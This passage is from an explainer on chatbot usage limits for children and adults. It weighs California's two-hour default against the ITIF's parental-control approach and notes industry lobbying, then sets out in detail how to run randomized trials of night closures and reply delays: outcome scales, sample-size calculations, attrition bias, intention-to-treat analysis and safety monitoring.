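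Nobody has good estimates of *m* or *k* for chatbots. Some people do switch apps, since users of the companion app Soulmate tried to rebuild their companions on other platforms after it shut down. But *m* is probably lower for limits that people set for themselves, because those people want to cut down rather than just switch apps.

Companies also have an interest in exaggerating this risk. Any company can say that its users would be worse off elsewhere, and if they all say it, none has to change. A law that covers every company weakens this excuse because competitors have the same limit. California's two-hour default for children only partly achieves this, because each company counts its hours separately.

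### Rules for children, and what companies want from them

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), from the policy think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, advises legislators not to regulate time limits. It also opposes age checks for all users, banning minors from chatbots, and what it calls the "addiction" narrative. Its main complaint is that legislators are copying social media rules that didn't work and would cut children off from useful tools. Nearly 100 state bills on chatbots could also leave companies with conflicting duties across states.

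Ambrose accepts that recent child suicides show a need for regulation. The report recommends parental controls, including time limits, and a "child flag". To set the flag, a parent would record on a phone or computer that its user is a child, and the device would pass this on to apps and websites. Parents would have to do this only once per device, and chatbot companies wouldn't need to collect identity documents from everyone.

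The disagreement with California is therefore narrower than it first appears, because SB 1119 also lets parents change the time limit. The difference is that the limit starts on. If a parent does nothing, a child in California will have two hours a day, while under Ambrose's approach the child would have no limit. The better default depends partly on how many parents open the settings. Many parents of Character.AI users didn't know that their children talked to chatbots, which favours a limit that is already on. The risk to schoolwork favours Ambrose's approach, because the same two hours may have to cover both homework and romantic role-play.

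Better evidence about parents and homework could settle much of this, but not whether the state should choose a default for families at all. Doubts about "addiction" also weaken the case for time limits less than Ambrose suggests, since a legislator could want a fourteen-year-old to stop chatting at night just so they sleep.

Companies have tried to shape these laws as well as oppose them. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Google and other technology companies have been helping to write state chatbot safety rules while seeking exemptions for some of their key products. In California, the coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce wanted SB 1119 to be less prescriptive.

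Some exemptions from limits on availability make sense, such as one for a bank's customer service bot. Companies know their products, but an exemption should depend on how people use a product, not on how the company describes it. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, most people who used AI for companionship or emotional support used a general-purpose assistant. A law that covered only apps sold as companions would miss most of these users.

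A company's position on time limits for children is easier to judge if you know how the limits would affect its business. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be adults, so a limit would reduce use of the app very little. OpenAI said it would show no ads to users it believed to be under 18, so it would spend money on computing for a free teenage user's third hour and earn nothing from advertisers. For both companies, the larger costs would probably come from checking ages and wrongly restricting adults. An app that sells companionship to teenagers would also lose paid use, and has the most to gain from an exemption.

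## Testing a change in timing or access

Nobody has published a trial that kept a chatbot open all night for some users and closed it overnight for others. A company could run one on its own product in a few months. Outside researchers could too, though they would have to build the chatbot and recruit users.

### Stating the comparison

A good research question specifies who takes part, what changes for them, what the comparison group gets, how long the change lasts, and which result matters most. For example, among adults who used a companion app after midnight at least eight times last month, does blocking access from midnight to 6 a.m. for twelve weeks lead to more sleep than leaving access unchanged?

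The team should also decide which effects would be too small to act on. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, used a standardised effect of 0.10 as that threshold. If the team registers these choices publicly before the trial, nobody can pick the most favourable result afterwards.

Without a comparison group, even a large improvement is hard to interpret. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety who used a chatbot made for such problems. Within ten weeks, depression symptoms fell by 0.93 standard deviations. But everyone had the chatbot, so its effect can't be separated from the improvement some would have had anyway, since people tend to seek help when they feel worst.

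Claims of harm have the same weakness. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these procedures before their centres introduced AI and 22.4 percent afterwards. They may have lost skill, but other things could also have changed over the same period.

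### Randomising speed and access separately

To separate the effect of a slow reply from the effect of limited access, the team can assign each person at random to one of four versions:

| | Open all day and night | Closed from midnight to 6 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Reply appears as soon as it is ready | A | B |
| Reply appears after at least 9 seconds | C | D |

A trial can test both closing a chatbot at night and delaying its replies by using four groups, one for each combination of the two changes. Comparing everyone whose chatbot closes at night with everyone whose chatbot stays open shows the effect of closing, and comparing everyone who gets delayed replies with everyone who gets instant ones shows the effect of the delay. Everyone counts in both comparisons, so the trial needs no more people than a test of one change alone.

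All four versions need the same model, instructions and memory, and any update should reach everyone on the same day. Zhang and colleagues couldn't see what Character.AI changed during their year-long survey, so they don't know whether a new model affected the results. The app should give the closing notice in plain words. If the companion instead says it will miss the user, the trial will test the effect of that message as well as the closing time.

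A delay can also change how long people chat, so the team should record waiting time and active time separately. It shouldn't adjust the main result for minutes of use, because those are partly an effect of the delay.

A test of break reminders should randomise people, not sessions. Someone who sees a reminder on Monday may stop earlier on Tuesday without one, which would make the reminder look less useful than it is.

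### Choosing outcomes

For a tool that people use to learn or work, the main outcome should be what they can do without it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. People asked more often when help was easier to get. Those who had asked did worse once the AI was gone, and their earlier scores with AI overstated their skill. Since people chose whether to ask, a trial should compare everyone who had easy access to help with everyone who had harder access, whether or not they asked.

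Office work needs a different test. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants wrote an email about a problem, some of them with AI. Everyone then answered paid questions without AI, including one from an imaginary boss who hadn't read the email and wanted to know the problem's root cause. A test could also record how soon people give up, since *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* found that people quit more readily after getting help from AI. Such losses don't always appear; *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cites a study that detected none.

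Researchers studying companionship mostly use questionnaires. Fang and colleagues used the first four below. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the companion paper on the same trial, had listed those four in its registered plan. The fifth is the subject of *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026).

| Scale | What it measures | Main limit |
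|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8 questions | Feeling isolated | Doesn't count how much company someone has |
| Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 questions | Contact with family and friends | Probably too coarse to register one more evening with a friend |
| Affective Dependence Scale, "craving" questions | Needing the chatbot and feeling distress without it | Psychologists wrote it about dependence on people |
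| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Compulsive use that causes harm | Most people score near the bottom |
| LLM-D12, 12 questions | Relying on a model for tasks and decisions, and treating it as a companion | One total can hide which kind of reliance someone has |

After a week of Fang's trial, average dependence was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. When most people score near the minimum, even an effective intervention can't lower the average much, and severe dependence in a few people hardly raises it.

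The last scale also combines two kinds of reliance in one total. Someone who agrees that a chatbot is "my go-to for assistance in decision-making" may just be saving time at work, while someone who agrees that it "helps me feel less alone" may be very isolated. They could get the same total, so a trial should report the two kinds separately.

Questions about dependence can also be harder for one group in an access trial to answer. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* includes an item on whether people feel "uneasy, anxious, or upset" when they can't use AI chatbots. People whose app closes every night can answer from experience, while people with unlimited access have to imagine it. Researchers could give everyone the same one-day break at the end of the trial and ask about it the next morning.

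Behavioral measures can supplement self-reports. Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot after the last task, and 44 percent did. Those who said goodbye reported much more sadness about the conversations ending.

Zhao's study of people who gave up AI for two weeks shows why usage logs matter. Two weeks after the break, participants said they were using AI considerably less than the comparison group, but Zhao and colleagues found no reliable difference among those who shared their ChatGPT records.

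None of the five scales properly measures sleep. A short morning diary can record when people put the phone down, fell asleep and woke. Daily questions can also cover time spent with others. In Zhao's study, the gap in daily socialising widened over the two weeks, which a single survey at the end could not have shown.

Finally, the team should ask people a month later whether they are glad of the time they spent with the chatbot, and let them choose which version to keep. Some effects take time to appear. Two weeks after the break, but not at the end of it, Zhao's participants felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the comparison group.

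### Working out how many people to recruit

To compare two equal groups, a trial needs roughly this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists.

| Effect size | Per group, nobody leaves | Per group, 20% leave | Per group, 63% leave |
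|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 160 | 200 | 440 |
| 0.20 | 390 | 490 | 1,060 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 1,960 | 4,230 |

The top row shows the size of the difference in thoughtfulness that Tan found between waits of 2 and 9 seconds, and the bottom row the size of the drop in loneliness that Zhao found. Detecting an effect a third as large takes about ten times as many people.

The last column uses the participant losses in Zhang's year-long survey, many of which were avoidable. The researchers could contact people only through the recruitment website, and 92 percent of the roughly 480 people still on it answered. A team that collects email addresses at the start, with permission, could probably keep far more people.

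In the four-version trial, detecting an effect of 0.10 from either change takes 3,140 people who finish, or 785 per version. Detecting whether the delay's effect is 0.10 larger when the app closes at night takes four times as many, about 12,600.

A trial needs fewer participants if it also measures the outcome beforehand. If people's scores before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first score cuts the required sample by about half, from 1,570 to 800 per group. Zhao's study was planned with enough people to detect effects of 0.3, and it could detect one of 0.10 partly because it surveyed everyone repeatedly. Small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it, so a follow-up should plan for a smaller one.

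Recruiting the right people saves even more. A two-hour cap may affect only two users in ten, as in the earlier example. Suppose it improves their sleep by 0.3 standard deviations:

everyone in the trial: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so 15.7 / 0.06² ≈ 4,360 people per group

only people who would reach the cap: 15.7 / 0.3² ≈ 175 people per group

The second trial is far cheaper and answers the more useful question. But the company can't use it to learn how the cap affects everyone else, such as people who start to treat two hours as a target.

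### How a trial can give the wrong answer

Novelty can distort a short test. The warmer chatbots in Kirk's trial lost most of their lead in engagement within twenty conversations, so a three-day test would have exaggerated their appeal. A closing time may also annoy people most in the first week, before they find something else to do at that hour. The team should therefore analyze the later weeks separately. It should also take a measurement before the final week, because Kirk's participants grew sadder when they were about to lose the chatbot.

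**Switching to other assistants.** Zhao's team blocked other assistants only in participants' Chrome browsers. It also checked their ChatGPT accounts for messages from any device, but it could have missed someone using a different assistant on a phone. Researchers can block alternatives to learn what happens when people use AI less. A company deciding on a cap for its own app should leave them available and ask people what else they used, because switching is part of the cap's effect.

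**Heavy users dropping out.** In Zhang's survey, each additional standard deviation of use at the start lowered the odds of returning a year later by about 37 percent. This can create a benefit out of nothing. Suppose each group has 800 light users with an average loneliness of 2.0 and 200 heavy users with an average of 3.0, and that a cap has no effect. Half the heavy users in the capped group leave in annoyance:

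no cap: (800 × 2.0 + 200 × 3.0) / 1,000 = 2.20

cap: (800 × 2.0 + 100 × 3.0) / 900 ≈ 2.11

The capped group now appears 0.09 points less lonely. Given the spread of scores in Fang's trial, that is about 0.12 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect Zhao found.

Hwang and colleagues found that people's views of their own AI companions strongly predicted how they rated a plain study chatbot. Participants who already have a companion may therefore react to a new app's closing time as they would to losing their existing companion. The team should ask which companions participants already use and spread those users evenly across the versions. Giving the same person unlimited access for a month and then a cap for a month is risky for similar reasons, since habits from the first month will affect the second.

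**Averages can hide harm to a few people.** In Hull's study, the average improvement was large, but 57 percent of people belonged to a group that did not respond. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), which reports the five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues, found that participants mostly denied being dependent on AI, yet 22 reported at least one of five symptoms. However, the symptoms were no more common among people the researchers had encouraged to chat than among those who used AI as usual, at about 15 percent in each group.

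Detecting rare harms requires large trials. To detect a rise from 2 to 3 percent in the share of people who become seriously dependent, a trial needs about 3,800 people per group. If a trial can't be that large, its report should state how large an increase the trial could have missed.

### Analysing people by the group they were assigned to

The main analysis should be an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who ignored the cap, used another app or quit. This keeps the groups comparable. It also estimates the effect a company can expect if it introduces the change, since real users will ignore caps too.

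Fang's team analysed 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, leaving out those who skipped the daily task three days running or hardly used the chatbot. That can be reasonable in a study of the effects of regular use, but in a trial of a cap, the same rule would remove the people who found the cap hardest to live with.

An intention-to-treat analysis works only if the team keeps collecting data from people who stop following the rules, so the team should pay participants for surveys whether or not they comply. In Zhao's study, people who gave up AI for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, while those who gave it up for one day got $5.71. At the end of the two weeks, 86 percent of the two-week group answered the survey, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group. The bonus may well explain the difference.

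The team can then estimate the effect on people who complied, as a second result. About 81 percent of Zhao's two-week group who finished the study complied fully. If the others got no benefit at all, the drop in loneliness among those who complied was about:

0.10 / 0.81 ≈ 0.12 standard deviations

Some of the others probably cut down without stopping completely, so this is a rough upper estimate. Where answers are still missing, the team should check whether its conclusion holds under pessimistic guesses about them.

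### Protecting participants and knowing when to stop

People at immediate risk of suicide should get help instead of a place in the trial. Excluding everyone who is lonely or depressed would be safer, but the trial couldn't show how the change affects the people the change is meant to protect. The team could start with adults at low risk and widen the trial after a first safety review. A separate crisis assistant should be available all night in every version tested.

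Kirk's trial put a "Report Harm" button in every conversation. Pressing it ended the session and alerted the researchers, and participants used it only for technical problems. They also got weekly information about the topics they had discussed, and advice on relationships with AI when the study ended. Fang's team watched for extreme daily use and saw none. In Hull's study, clinicians checked that the automated safeguards had escalated worrying cases correctly. Any participant should be able to leave their version immediately and still answer the surveys.

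A small independent board, with no stake in the product, should review serious events at dates set in advance. Suppose 20 people have needed emergency help, 15 using versions that close at night and 5 using the others. If closing made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 times in 100. That is enough reason to pause recruitment and examine each case, though it doesn't prove that the closure caused the emergencies.

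The board shouldn't rely on the chatbot's own crisis detector to count these events. An app that is closed at 3 a.m. records no messages about suicide at that hour, so the closure would look safer than it is. Surveys, and calls to people who stop responding, take longer but give a fairer comparison.

Stopping a trial early because the results look good requires a stricter rule. If a change has no effect, a team that checks its main result five times, and stops the first time the result passes the usual 5 percent significance threshold, has about a 14 percent chance of announcing an effect. A common remedy is to stop early for benefit only if a result that strong would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials.

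### Software, and data that only companies hold

Tan and colleagues have published the software from their latency experiment on GitHub as gpt-chatbot-emu, along with their anonymised data. It shows a chat window inside an online survey, holds each reply until the chosen wait has passed, then displays the text at a fixed speed. It also logs prompts, copying and pasting. A team reusing it would have to replace GPT-4o with a current model and add opening hours or caps. The team should also run a pilot first, because Tan's team lost the logs of 34 of the 343 people who finished to a fault while the page loaded.

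Companies have much of the information that outsiders struggle to collect. They know how many accounts are active at 3 a.m., how often people reach a limit, and how many then pay to lift it or cancel. They also have the results of their own experiments. Researchers can ask users to donate their chat histories, but only 237 of the 1,131 people in the Character.AI survey did so, and people who share their chats may differ from those who don't. In Fang's trial, participants agreed to let researchers analyse their conversations, and OpenAI removed personal details before passing the data to MIT.

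A company's logs don't show what people do outside the app, so a trial also needs survey answers, linked to the logs with users' consent. An outside team could keep the record of which answers belong to which user, so the company never learns which customers said they couldn't stop using the app.
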